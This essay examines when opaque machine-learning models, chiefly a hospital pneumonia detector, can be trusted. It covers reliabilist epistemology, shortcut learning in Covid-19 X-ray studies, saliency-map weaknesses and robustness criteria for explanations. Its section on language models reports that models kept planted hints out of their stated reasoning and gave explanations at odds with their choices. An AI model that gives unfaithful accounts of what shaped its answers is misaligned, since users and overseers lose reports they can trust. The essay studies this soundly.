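Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator should get, and adding up the favourable ones would be a mistake because they may overlap. Suppose staff think the model has a 50% chance of being good enough for fixed images. They then run a check that 90% of good models and 30% of bad models would pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is good enough rises to 75%. Passing a second, independent check of the same strength would raise it to 90%. But if every model that passes the first check would also pass the second, the probability stays at 75%.

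Evidence that looks varied may not be independent. Two models with different designs may agree because they learned the same shortcut from the same images. A model's record in use can also depend on its own outputs. If doctors send patients home when the model detects no pneumonia, and those patients go to another hospital when they get worse, the missed cases will never appear in the error reports.

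### Faces and criminal records

Durán uses a network that classified people as criminals from their faces to argue that accuracy alone doesn't make a system reliable. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. To check that the network had not just memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

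Durán accepts the high accuracy for the sake of argument but denies that anyone could justifiably believe the network's outputs. What counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and the network used no knowledge of these or of psychology. Durán argues that transparency wouldn't help. Even if it showed that the curve of someone's mouth led to the label "criminal", that curve wouldn't be a good reason to call them a criminal.

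This argument is a problem for Durán. If a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, and this network did so over an appropriate range of cases, it would be reliable by definition, however poor the theory behind it. To avoid this conclusion, Durán must either add a requirement unrelated to how often the outputs are true, or deny that the network would be right most of the time.

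There are good reasons to deny it. Wu and Zhang collected the photographs of people without convictions from the internet, while those of convicted people came from the police. The network may therefore have learned differences between the two sources, as the Covid-19 model did with its two collections of X-rays. Randomizing the labels can't rule this out, because it also removes the connection between label and source. Durán also doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more diverse set of photographs.

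The network's reported 0.954 is a ranking score, like those for the X-rays from Spain. Durán takes it to show that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but a model's accuracy can be lower than its ranking score. Even a classifier that was correct for 95% of people with convictions and 95% of people without them would do badly in an ordinary city. If 100 of 10,000 residents had convictions, it would flag 95 of them along with 495 of the others, so 84% of its flags would be wrong.

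The case therefore shows only that a high test score isn't enough, which is a weaker conclusion than Durán wants. Tests on photographs from a single source, with a realistic share of convictions, could expose the problem without any theory of crime. Scientific knowledge is still useful as a warning that a result may be wrong. Nothing in psychology or law suggests that faces reveal convictions, so people should look for a flaw in the data before they believe a score of 0.954.

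The error in Durán's other medical example is harder to detect by testing. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and found that patients with asthma had a low risk in the data. The pattern was real, because doctors had given those patients more intensive care, and a test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if doctors had sent asthma patients home because of the low predicted risk, they would have removed the treatment that kept the risk low. Staff who check a prediction against the right outcome also have to ask whether that outcome depended on care that the prediction might lead them to withhold.

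### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised a different objection to judging algorithms by their success rate, arguing that one egregious mistake can stop us regarding an algorithm as reliable even if the mistake barely changes the rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of forensic experts using a program that has always identified the right suspect from an image of a face. Then it identifies an innocent person. The experts can tolerate this mistake while DNA evidence provides a check, but it matters far more in a case without DNA evidence, where the program's answer may decide the verdict.

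Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, so people can guard against them by improving the indicators. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is an example. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had produced a number for horizontal velocity that was too big for the storage format, which could only hold values up to 32,767. Engineers had reused that part of the software from the Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Its record on the Ariane 4 was therefore an inadequate indicator of its reliability on the Ariane 5.

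The reply works well for Ariane 5 because investigators found a specific check that someone should have made. It is less convincing if defenders treat every serious error as proof that some indicator was inadequate, because then no such error could count against computational reliabilism.

Part of Humphreys's objection concerns harm, which affects whether people should use a system more than whether its outputs are usually true. But a serious error can also be evidence of a wider problem. If the pneumonia model misses an obvious case in a patient with a pacemaker, staff should collect more images of patients with pacemakers. If it misses 12 of 40 pneumonias in these patients, staff have found a group for which they shouldn't rely on it. If it misses none of the 40, the original error was probably more isolated, though the miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. One terrible mistake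 is a good reason to stop relying on the model while staff investigate, but not always a reason to give it up, since good radiologists occasionally make terrible mistakes too.

### Whether the indicators assume what they should establish

Grote, Genin and Sullivan object that the indicators depend on the well-ordered scientific practice they are supposed to secure. Validation is good evidence only if people use appropriate tests and report bad results, and a history of success only if someone keeps track of failures. Experts can help only if they have learned from their field which results to suspect. If these conditions hold, a model with favourable indicators is probably reliable, but if they don't, a supplier can present the same indicators for a bad model.

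The objection is serious because machine learning often falls short of this ideal. For example, many of the airline tasks in τ-bench are faulty, and software produced the labels for the Maryland X-rays. A supplier could cite good results on both as evidence of technical performance, and the many published papers that used them as evidence of acceptance by the community.

But the hospital doesn't have to take all its evidence from machine learning. When it compares the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, it relies on medical practices such as laboratory tests, CT scans and follow-up appointments, which doctors have been correcting for much longer. These practices can be faulty too, but their faults are unlikely to match the model's. The objection therefore greatly weakens published benchmarks, the supplier's history of use and the opinions of the supplier's experts, but it does little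 to weaken a test that the hospital runs on its own patients, with diagnoses established without the model.

Computational reliabilism can justify a belief in an opaque system's output once good evidence exists, but it gives a hospital little help in telling good evidence from bad. Durán says that its indicators of reliability are provisional, can conflict, and differ in importance from case to case. To judge the evidence, staff need the statistical and experimental methods of the people who run tests.

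Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that AI disrupts scientific practice. Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, and on a common view they do so by trusting colleagues who can take responsibility for it. An AI system can't take responsibility, and if it is opaque, there may be no colleague who understands everything it has learned and could take responsibility on its behalf. Koskinen therefore calls reliance on such systems "blind".

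In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers that developers can be responsible for how their systems process information even when the systems are opaque. Peters adds that some uncertainty is unavoidable in all empirical science, because any conclusion about new cases drawn from observed ones may be wrong. That is true, but the amount of uncertainty matters, and it is much larger after a test in one hospital than after tests in 30.

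*Of Opaque Oracles* argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, if they have compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable in the relevant context. They must still trust the people who produced that evidence, but nobody has to understand everything the network has learned. This example is enough to refute the claim that reliance on an opaque system is always blind, but it is an unusually favourable case, because scientists could compare AlphaFold2's predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Such evidence is harder to get for a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, because the outcome takes years to appear and may never appear if the prisoner is not released.

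### Baron, Fan and Robertson on trust without explanation

In 2025, three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether people should trust AI systems that nobody can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, began the exchange by arguing that explainability is unnecessary for any kind of trust that is appropriate for AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

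1. People can appropriately rely on a system if they have enough evidence that it works well, including in varied circumstances.
2. They can get this evidence from the system's outputs, without an explanation of its workings.
3. Some kinds of trust add only an unquestioning attitude, or a willingness to let the system make decisions. These don't require an explanation either.
4. Other kinds of trust involve expecting goodwill or moral commitment, and do require an understanding of why the trusted party acts as it does. But they are inappropriate for current AI systems, which have no goodwill or moral commitments.

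In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview on the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, Baron defends the first two premises with an imaginary device. Someone finds an alien object in a field, and it turns out to be very good at recommending recipes they like. Nobody could explain it even in principle, yet after enough good recipes it seems fine to rely on it. Baron adds that an explanation would make reliance easier, and that society might still have moral reasons to prefer systems people can understand, even if those systems are less efficient.

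Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that people can't appropriately trust an AI system if it is opaque. Robertson (2025) defends Baron against Fan in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. According to Robertson, Baron makes a conditional claim, that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis", meaning good grounds for expecting its past success to continue. A defence of Baron therefore doesn't have to show that every opaque system with a good record deserves trust.

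The outcome of the exchange depends on whether anyone can have a sound inductive basis without an explanation. If they can, opacity alone doesn't disqualify a system, and Fan's conclusion would need support from a kind of trust that involves more than Baron allows. If they can't, Baron's second premise is false, and the argument fails even with the distinctions between kinds of trust.

Baron seems right that people can reasonably rely on a system nobody can explain. Patients had good inductive grounds for taking aspirin in 1950, when nobody knew how it worked. But the recipe device makes the claim look easier to defend than it is, because its owner will notice a bad meal at once and a bad meal does little harm. Suppose the device identifies edible mushrooms instead, and has been right 300 times in one forest. Those successes give little reason to rely on it in another forest, where a poisonous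 species looks almost the same as an edible one. An explanation might help, for instance by revealing that the device ignores the one feature that separates the two species. Testing the device on samples of both species and having a laboratory check its answers would also help.

This suggests a weaker version of Fan's conclusion. If people can't test a system in the conditions that matter, they may need some understanding of how it works before they have a sound inductive basis for relying on it. Baron's first premise is compatible with this, since it already requires evidence from varied circumstances. The dispute would then be about particular uses, and neither side could settle it for all AI systems at once.

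The third premise is less secure than the first two. Baron thinks evidence that a system has worked well over time is enough to justify an unquestioning attitude, and points out that people already take this attitude to most technology. But a good record can stop being good evidence when conditions change, and people who have stopped questioning a system are less likely to notice the change. A ward doctor could reasonably stop questioning the pneumonia model on fixed images if someone else at the hospital kept checking its error rate and the mix of scanners, but it would be risky for everyone there to stop.

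*Trust in AI* (2022) makes a bolder claim than Baron's. It argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that "black-box interaction", which means observing what a system does with its inputs, is both. The claim about interpretability is plausible, since people can understand exactly how a system works and see that it works badly. The claim that observation is always sufficient is harder to accept, because no amount of observation on fixed scanners would justify trust in the model's answers on portable ones. Observation also doesn't seem strictly necessary, since a mathematical proof could justify trust in a very simple program.

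### Meeting the aims of explanation by other means

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a single problem for explanations to solve. People use "interpretable" and "explainable" in many senses, and they usually want an interpretable system as a means to something else, such as justified beliefs or fair treatment. Krishnan recommends pursuing those aims directly, because treating interpretability as the aim leads people to overlook other ways of achieving them.

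Suppose the hospital worries that the pneumonia model treats women unfairly. It would learn more by comparing the model's error rates for men and women than by checking an explanation of the model for any use of the patient's sex. A model can rely on features that differ between men and women without using sex as such, and a model that does use sex might be more accurate for both. If the model misses 4 of 100 pneumonias in men and 12 of 100 in women, the hospital has reason to worry whatever the explanation shows. An explanation might then help engineers find the cause, though they could also try adding more images of women to the training data and repeating the test.

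Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose justifiability as a substitute for transparency. Transparency concerns how an algorithm works, while justifiability is its ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability does more for fairness, trust, planning, and people's ability to contest decisions. A patient who disputes a diagnosis of pneumonia probably has little use for a description of the network's calculations. Seeing the cloudy area in the lung and hearing why it suggests an infection would help more.

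This kind of justification is easiest to provide when it is least needed. If a radiologist can look at each image and confirm the model's answer, the hospital is checking the model instead of relying on it. If the model detects a pattern that no radiologist can see, its record in similar cases may be the only available reason to think its answer is correct. A patient may reasonably find that unsatisfying, but it can be a good reason, as it was for aspirin.

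Krishnan's approach requires the hospital to say what purpose an explanation would serve and then look for the best way to achieve that purpose. Tests are usually better than explanations for estimating accuracy on known scanners or comparing error rates between groups. A substitute for explanation is harder to find when the hospital wants to predict how the model will perform with a scanner that doesn't exist yet, because there are no images from it to test the model on.

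## What explanations add to a judgement of reliability

Suppose a new version of the hospital's portable scanner will come out next year, and the hospital wants to know now whether the pneumonia model will work with it. Some people would say that nobody can judge this without an explanation of how the model reaches its answers, in which case no amount of testing can make up for the lack of one. Others would say only that an explanation would help. It would then be one kind of evidence among several, and the hospital would have to ask how good that evidence is.

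### The argument that explanations are necessary

Every test is finite. Suppose staff blur the hospital's images in steps and find that the model is right on 98% of them with no blur, 96% at level 1 and 94% at level 2. If b is the level of blur, both of these formulas fit all three results exactly:

98 − 2b

98 − 2b − 5b(b − 1)(b − 2)

At level 3 the first formula gives 92% and the second gives 62%. Testing level 3 would rule out at least one of them, but other formulas would fit the four results and disagree about level 4. Staff need another reason to prefer the straight line, such as knowing that the model responds to large cloudy areas, which blur hides only gradually. That would explain why the model succeeds. According to this argument, any claim about untested conditions depends on an explanation.

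In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) develops this argument by comparing neural networks with scientific theories. Every estimate of a model's errors depends on assumptions that no test can fully confirm. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. Scorzato argues that people rely on scientific theories partly because they apply a few assumptions to a great many phenomena. Scientists can list the assumptions, criticise them, and work out what would follow if one were false.

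A list of a neural network's assumptions would have to include everything needed to reproduce its predictions. The list could omit the network's random starting values if training led to the same predictions from any of them, but nobody has found simple rules that guarantee this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network that differed only in their starting values, and the copies disagreed on many photographs. So the list has to include either the starting values and the training data or the finished network's parameters, which may number in the billions. Scorzato equates a model's interpretability with the simplicity of this list, so by this measure a network can be hard to interpret even for an engineer who knows every line of its code.

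This matters for reliability because estimating a model's errors means first deciding which rival models might also be correct, then calculating how far their predictions differ. Physicists mostly agree on the serious rivals to a theory. For a large network, countless slightly different networks fit the data about equally well, and it is unclear which to include. Scientists can also usually say where a theory applies in terms of things people can measure. The hospital can't do this for its model if nobody knows which features the model has learned, so it can't tell whether the model applies to the new scanner.

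Grote and colleagues report a related argument by Duede. People rely on a scientific instrument partly because they can assess the procedure it follows, and opacity prevents them from assessing a machine-learning model in the same way. Duede concludes that such models need a new concept of reliability, but doesn't develop one.

Scorzato's argument is most persuasive about conditions outside the test. It is less persuasive about cases from the same source as the test images, because predictions about those need only the assumption that the hospital chose its test images at random. That assumption is equally simple however complicated the network is. Scorzato rightly replies that future data may differ from past data, but staff can investigate whether their patients and scanners are changing without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

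Scorzato's conclusion is also a matter of degree, namely that lower interpretability makes an assessment of reliability less plausible. Scorzato makes an exception for cases where someone checks the outputs independently, such as when a laboratory tests possible drugs suggested by a network.

### Accounts that leave the network closed

Scorzato doesn't require anyone to follow a network's calculations step by step. Many scientific theories yield predictions only after a computer has carried out millions of operations that no expert could reproduce by hand. Scientists don't need to, because they understand the few equations that determine the whole calculation. By the same reasoning, an explanation of why a model should keep succeeding might concern its task, its data or its training instead of its inner workings.

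Some tasks have a limited range of inputs. Scorzato mentions reading printed characters in a small number of fonts, where developers might train a network on nearly every input it could receive. They would have to include changes in position, background and noise, and would still find it hard to prove that they had missed nothing.

Knowledge of the data can rule out particular shortcuts. If every hospital supplied training images of healthy and ill patients in the same proportions, the model can't have succeeded by recognising which hospital an image came from. Knowledge of the training can support a prediction about new equipment. Suppose the supplier trained the model repeatedly on images from 39 of 40 scanner designs, leaving out a different design each time, and accuracy on the omitted design was always between 93% and 96%. The hospital would then have good reason to expect similar accuracy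 on a 41st design, unless that design was very unusual.

Krishnan makes a similar point about comparing a model's answers with other evidence. People can study the training data and test which features a classifier responds to without examining the steps in its calculation. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) thinks these substitutes achieve a lot but leave some questions open. For instance, software can flag an image as unlike the training images, but it can't determine whether the model has handled that image sensibly. And if a radiologist and the model use the same features of an image but reach opposite conclusions, a list of those features won't show which of them weighed the features better.

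These are good reasons to want explanations, though Buijsman acknowledges that it is partly an empirical question whether explanations help people catch more mistakes. The reasons don't show that explanations of a network's inner workings are necessary. The argument from finite tests supports a weaker requirement, that people need some reason to think the untested conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. That reason could also provide the sound inductive basis that Baron and Robertson require for trusting a system nobody can explain.

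Robbins, whose argument Buijsman discusses, doubts that explanations are useful, because people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, they could write an ordinary program that applies those considerations instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write the rules. Nobody has managed to write exact rules for recognising cats, but anyone can see that a program has gone wrong if it identifies a cat by the sofa underneath it. Similarly, a radiologist who doesn't know how to program a pneumonia detector can still object to one that relies on the patient's shoulders.

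### The Covid-19 X-ray study

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee describe the Covid-19 detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders. Many groups had announced accurate Covid-19 detectors in the first months of the pandemic, but they usually published instructions for building a model rather than the model itself. The team therefore built and examined hundreds of its own models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

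The team assembled two sets of images from four public collections.

| Set | Images without Covid-19 | Images with Covid-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 112,120 from one US hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 408 from scientific papers and websites |
| Second | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

The first set followed other developers' practice. The team expected the second to contain fewer shortcuts because both of its collections came from the same region and research group.

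The models learned to rank images by how likely they were to show Covid-19. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Whichever set the team used for training, the models scored above 0.99 on new images from that set. On the other set, one group of models scored 0.76, losing about half of its advantage over guessing, and the other scored 0.70, losing about 60%.

DeGrave and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The labels might also have meant different things, because the Spanish collection counted anyone with a positive laboratory test, including people whose lungs may have looked normal. But the drop remained when the team counted only patients whose images showed signs of the disease according to a radiologist.

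The team then produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Their method starts from a reference image and gradually turns it into the image under study. At each stage it measures how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The importance of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where x is the image under study, x′ is the reference, f is the model's output, and the average covers many references and all the stages in between.

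Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for Covid-19 in these other places.

A second method used image-generating networks, which the team trained to make Covid-negative images look Covid-positive, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the side markers and the borders. The detectors nearly always classified the altered images as the type they had been altered to resemble. This confirmed that the changes together were enough to determine the classification, but it didn't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

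To separate them, the team edited images by hand. The results for the published examples follow, with the models' outputs converted to probabilities of Covid-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the marker from a Covid-19 image on an image without Covid-19 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
| Put the marker from an image without Covid-19 on a Covid-19 image | over 99.99% | 98.7% |
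| Move the shoulders to the top corners of an image without Covid-19 | about 1 in 76,000 | about 1 in 120 |

For comparison, the team swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size in each example. At most four of each thousand had a larger effect than the targeted edit. The targeted edits therefore mattered because of what they changed, not merely because the image had been altered. In the first example, the marker alone was nearly enough to reverse the answer. In the other two, the edit changed the odds more than a hundredfold but did not change the answer, so the models were also using something else.

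### What outside testing alone would have found

The outside tests revealed the failure before anyone made a saliency map. A hospital that required a score of 0.9 would have rejected these models without knowing what was wrong with them. The explanations then helped in deciding how to fix the models. More images from the same sources would have preserved the shortcuts, so DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital in a study contribute images both with and without Covid-19. Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design made little difference, while changing the data made a large one.

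An outside test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If more men than women have Covid-19 in both hospitals, recognising a patient's sex will raise a model's score somewhat in both. The direction of the X-rays is another possible shortcut. In DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish set, the rays passed from front to back in 58% of the images with Covid-19 but in only 5% of the others. A model that recognised only the direction would score about 0.77 on that set. Front-to-back images are usual with portable scanners, so this shortcut could work in many hospitals.

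DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. About half of that performance disappeared in the outside test, and they suspect that shortcuts common to both datasets account for some of the rest. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much these shortcuts contributed.

The choice of outside hospital also affects what a test finds. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) compared models' scores at the hospitals they were trained on with their scores elsewhere, and found a clear drop in three of five comparisons. Models trained on NIH images scored 0.750 at NIH, 0.695 at Mount Sinai in New York and 0.725 in Indiana. Someone who tested them only in Indiana would have seen little reason to worry, but that test was too small to be reassuring, since the true score there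 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.644 to 0.807.

The same study found a shortcut without using any explanation of the network. A model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the two. Pneumonia was much more common in one collection than in the other, so the researchers tried ranking patients by hospital alone, and this scored 0.861. When they tested the trained model on images from Indiana, its score fell to 0.815.

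Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" models designed to respond only to a difference in sharpness or contrast. The researchers first checked the detectives on images where they knew whether such a difference existed. The sharpness detectives scored perfectly when the images differed in sharpness and close to 0.5 when they didn't. If a detective can tell Covid-19 images from the others in a real collection, that collection contains a shortcut, whether or not a particular model uses it.

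DeGrave and colleagues say that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their study supports a more modest conclusion, since people who knew where the images came from could have predicted the failure, and the outside tests confirmed it. But someone has to think of sharpness before building a detector for it, whereas a saliency map can draw attention to a side marker that nobody had thought to check.

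### An irrelevant feature that does no harm

A model can use an irrelevant feature and still always be right. In an example from Vandenburgh, a model has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, another 0 or 1, which has nothing to do with the right answer. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5.

| x | y | z | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
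| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The answer matches x in every row, although y affects z in the last one. We can apply the saliency formula to that row, with x = 0 and y = 0 as the reference. As both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the sensitivity of z to x averages 1.15 and its sensitivity to y averages 0.15. These averages are the importance scores, which add up to 1.3, the value of z. The explanation accurately describes the calculation, and it gives about 12% of the credit to y, which is irrelevant to the answer.

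Someone who rejected the model for this reason would be rejecting a perfect model. It even meets the safety condition, since no possible input makes it wrong. Vandenburgh concludes that reliance on a wrong feature is only defeasible evidence of a fault, meaning that further information can cancel it. Here that information is the table, which lists every possible input, something no table could do for chest X-rays.

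A change of conditions can also make the irrelevant feature matter. Suppose a worn sensor reports 0.45 when the true value of x is 1. If y is 1, z is 0.585 and the model is still right. If y is 0, z is 0.45 and the model is wrong. For any reading between about 0.385 and 0.5, the model's answer depends on y. A saliency map that highlighted y while the sensor was new would have been a false alarm about the model's accuracy at the time but a useful warning about possible later errors. If the pneumonia model gives some weight to side markers but does well on every current scanner, the hospital should test it with the markers removed, especially on faint or blurred images, rather than reject it for using them.

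### Whether explanations reveal hidden faults

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut when they made their saliency maps, but a buyer may not suspect one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation. They planted artificial signals in training images so that they knew which models relied on a shortcut. They then applied three kinds of explanation. The first highlights parts of the input, as a saliency map does. The second measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". The third finds the training examples that most influenced an answer.

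None of the three was effective when the user didn't know what the planted signal was. They did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting methods also wrongly indicated that some models relied on the signal.

Explanations can be nearly useless as evidence when the method that produces them both misses shortcuts and raises false alarms. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a hidden shortcut, and a method flags 12 of these and 14 of the 70 sound models. Only 12 of the 26 flagged models have a shortcut, while 18 of the 74 unflagged models also have one. A clean result would therefore lower a buyer's estimate of the chance of a shortcut only from 30% to 24%.

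*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some of these methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and that researchers lacked a score for comparing different kinds of explanation fairly.

More recent results depend heavily on the type of shortcut. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech recordings so that a model for recognising emotions learned to rely on them. An explanation method located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. That seems likely for a cough, which happens at a definite moment and is easy to recognise, but a blurred background has no single location to highlight. In the paper's example, the method also gave the cough some importance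 for a model trained on the original recordings. This may have been accurate, since those recordings probably contained few coughs, but a developer could have mistaken it for a serious fault.

Explanations also have to help the people who read them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which participants studied a classifier's answers and then tried to predict its answers to new images. One task used photographs of huskies and wolves, chosen so that the classifier would pick up a bias; in the original version of this example, it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Some participants saw explanations while learning, others saw none, and a third group saw uninformative ones, to test whether seeing any picture at all would make people pay more attention. The uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanation did. A hospital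 therefore can't assume that an explanation of doubtful quality is harmless.

### Language models that explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict what the model will do. Its test compares the explanation with the model's answer to a slightly altered question. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whom a self-driving car should endanger. Its explanation was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving, but it chose to swerve on a related question. Other explanations failed because they left out a feature that affected the decision.

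Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints about the answer into questions and ran over 9,000 tests on 11 leading models. The models almost never mentioned the hints in their step-by-step reasoning, but acknowledged them when asked directly. Telling the models that someone was watching didn't help. Telling them to report hints did, but they then also reported hints that weren't there, and their accuracy fell. Since models sometimes report hints that aren't there, some of the acknowledgements may have been agreement with the question rather than accurate reports. Hints about what the user would prefer had the most influence, and the models mentioned them least.

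These two results are compatible because an explanation can help predict a model's answers in general and still omit the influence a particular user most needs to know about. If the hospital used a language model to summarise patients' records, for example, the summary might follow a diagnosis a doctor had hinted at, while the explanation listed only symptoms. Staff could check for this by submitting the same record with and without the hint.

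### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of relying on its outputs. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, ideally ones that people can recognise. An auditor might find a feature that is active only when an X-ray contains a side marker, and then check whether that feature affects the network's answer.

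*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews how well explanations reveal shortcuts. Sparse autoencoders have shown promise where data are scarce or contain errors, particularly if the shortcut is simple, and they can help find mislabelled examples. On data that differ from the training data, they often fail and frequently find nothing. A buyer would most want help with such data, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

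Mechanistic interpretability, a broader approach, borrows tools from neuroscience. Researchers experiment on a network to find out which internal mechanisms contribute to its answers. Grote and colleagues think that knowing these mechanisms could help people judge whether a model's procedure is reliable. But they warned in 2024 that the research was still young and might not make such judgements possible in the short term.

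An imperfect tool can still be useful if it catches faults that other tests miss. If ordinary tests caught 80% of serious faults, and an audit of internal activity caught half of the rest, the two together would catch 90%.

### Whether an explanation is itself robust

Staff who use an explanation to judge a model also need grounds for believing the explanation. Buijsman discusses Durán and Jongsma's argument that this leads to an infinite regress, because the tool that explains the model would need another tool to show that its explanation was correct. Buijsman replies that many explanation tools are simple enough to understand and correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. This answers the claim that a regress is unavoidable, but a person can understand exactly how a tool works and still not know whether its results are accurate for a particular network.

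In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different explanation methods with the same purpose to agree. Explanation method robustness requires each method to behave sensibly on its own, and comes first because agreement between unsound methods means little.

To apply the first criterion, write X(z) for one method's explanation of a case z, which consists of an input and the model's output. Write X̂(z) for another method's explanation of the same case, converted to the same format. The two agree if

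d(X(z), X̂(z)) < ε,

where d measures the difference between explanations and ε is the tolerance. Suppose one method attributes 70% of a pneumonia answer to the lungs, 20% to the side marker and 10% to everything else, and another gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The difference is that 10 percentage points have moved from the lungs to the marker, so with a tolerance of 15 points the methods agree. A third method that gave 15%, 75% and 10% would differ from the first by 55 points, and the hospital would have to find out why before using any of them.

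The second criterion requires a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Without the requirement for different explanations, a method could pass by highlighting the middle of every image, which would be perfectly stable but uninformative, like a classifier that always gives the same answer. Schuster and Boge add the same condition to the first criterion, so that two methods don't pass by agreeing on everything. They allow exceptions because different cases can sometimes have the same explanation.

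Popular methods have failed each of these requirements in studies that Schuster and Boge cite:

- LIME and another common method, SHAP, rarely gave the same explanation in some studies.
- Adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's predictions stayed the same.
- Most saliency maps looked strikingly similar for a trained network and for an untrained one with random parameters.
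- Nearly identical saliency maps accompanied two completely different predictions.

The third failure is especially serious because a map that looks the same for an untrained network can't show what the trained network has learned.

Failing the criteria is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence in its favour. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can all be wrong, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct. Methods can also share a weakness. LIME and SHAP both alter inputs and record how the output changes, so if the alterations produce unrealistic images, both may be wrong in the same way.

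DeGrave and colleagues checked their explanation more directly. When their maps highlighted the side markers, they moved the markers and watched the output change. This avoids the regress because it tests the explanation against the model's behaviour, without needing another explanation. The hospital could likewise use any explanation of the pneumonia model as a suggestion about which condition to vary next.

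Staff can only partly test how the model will perform on next year's scanner before it arrives. If an explanation indicates that the model depends on fine detail, they can sharpen or blur existing images to match the manufacturer's specifications and see whether accuracy holds. They can't imitate a difference that isn't in the specifications, so until the scanner arrives, any prediction about the effect of such a difference would rest on the explanation alone.

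## Deciding whether to rely on a system in a given use

The hospital can wait to judge the model on next year's scanner, but it has to decide now whether to rely on it with the scanners it already has. A test result alone can't settle that, because a success rate of 98% could be too low for one use and 68% high enough for another. The rate needed depends on how much harm an error does, what staff would do without the model, and whether anyone would catch the error in time.

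### How accurate a system has to be

Suppose the hospital wants to know when a radiologist should check the model's answers. Let p be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the radiologist would catch, L the harm that one error does, and k the cost of one check, measured on the same scale as the harm. If the radiologist never overturns a right answer, checking is worthwhile when

pcL > k.

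If an error is 40 times as bad as having to check an image, and the radiologist catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/32, or about 3%. The model is wrong on 2% of fixed images and 32% of portable ones, so the hospital should rely on it for fixed images and have a radiologist check the portable ones. Someone who looked only at the overall error rate of 5% would have every image checked, including the nine-tenths that are fixed images, where checking isn't worthwhile. If an error were 100 times as bad as having to check an image, the threshold would fall to 1.25%, and the radiologist should check the fixed images too.

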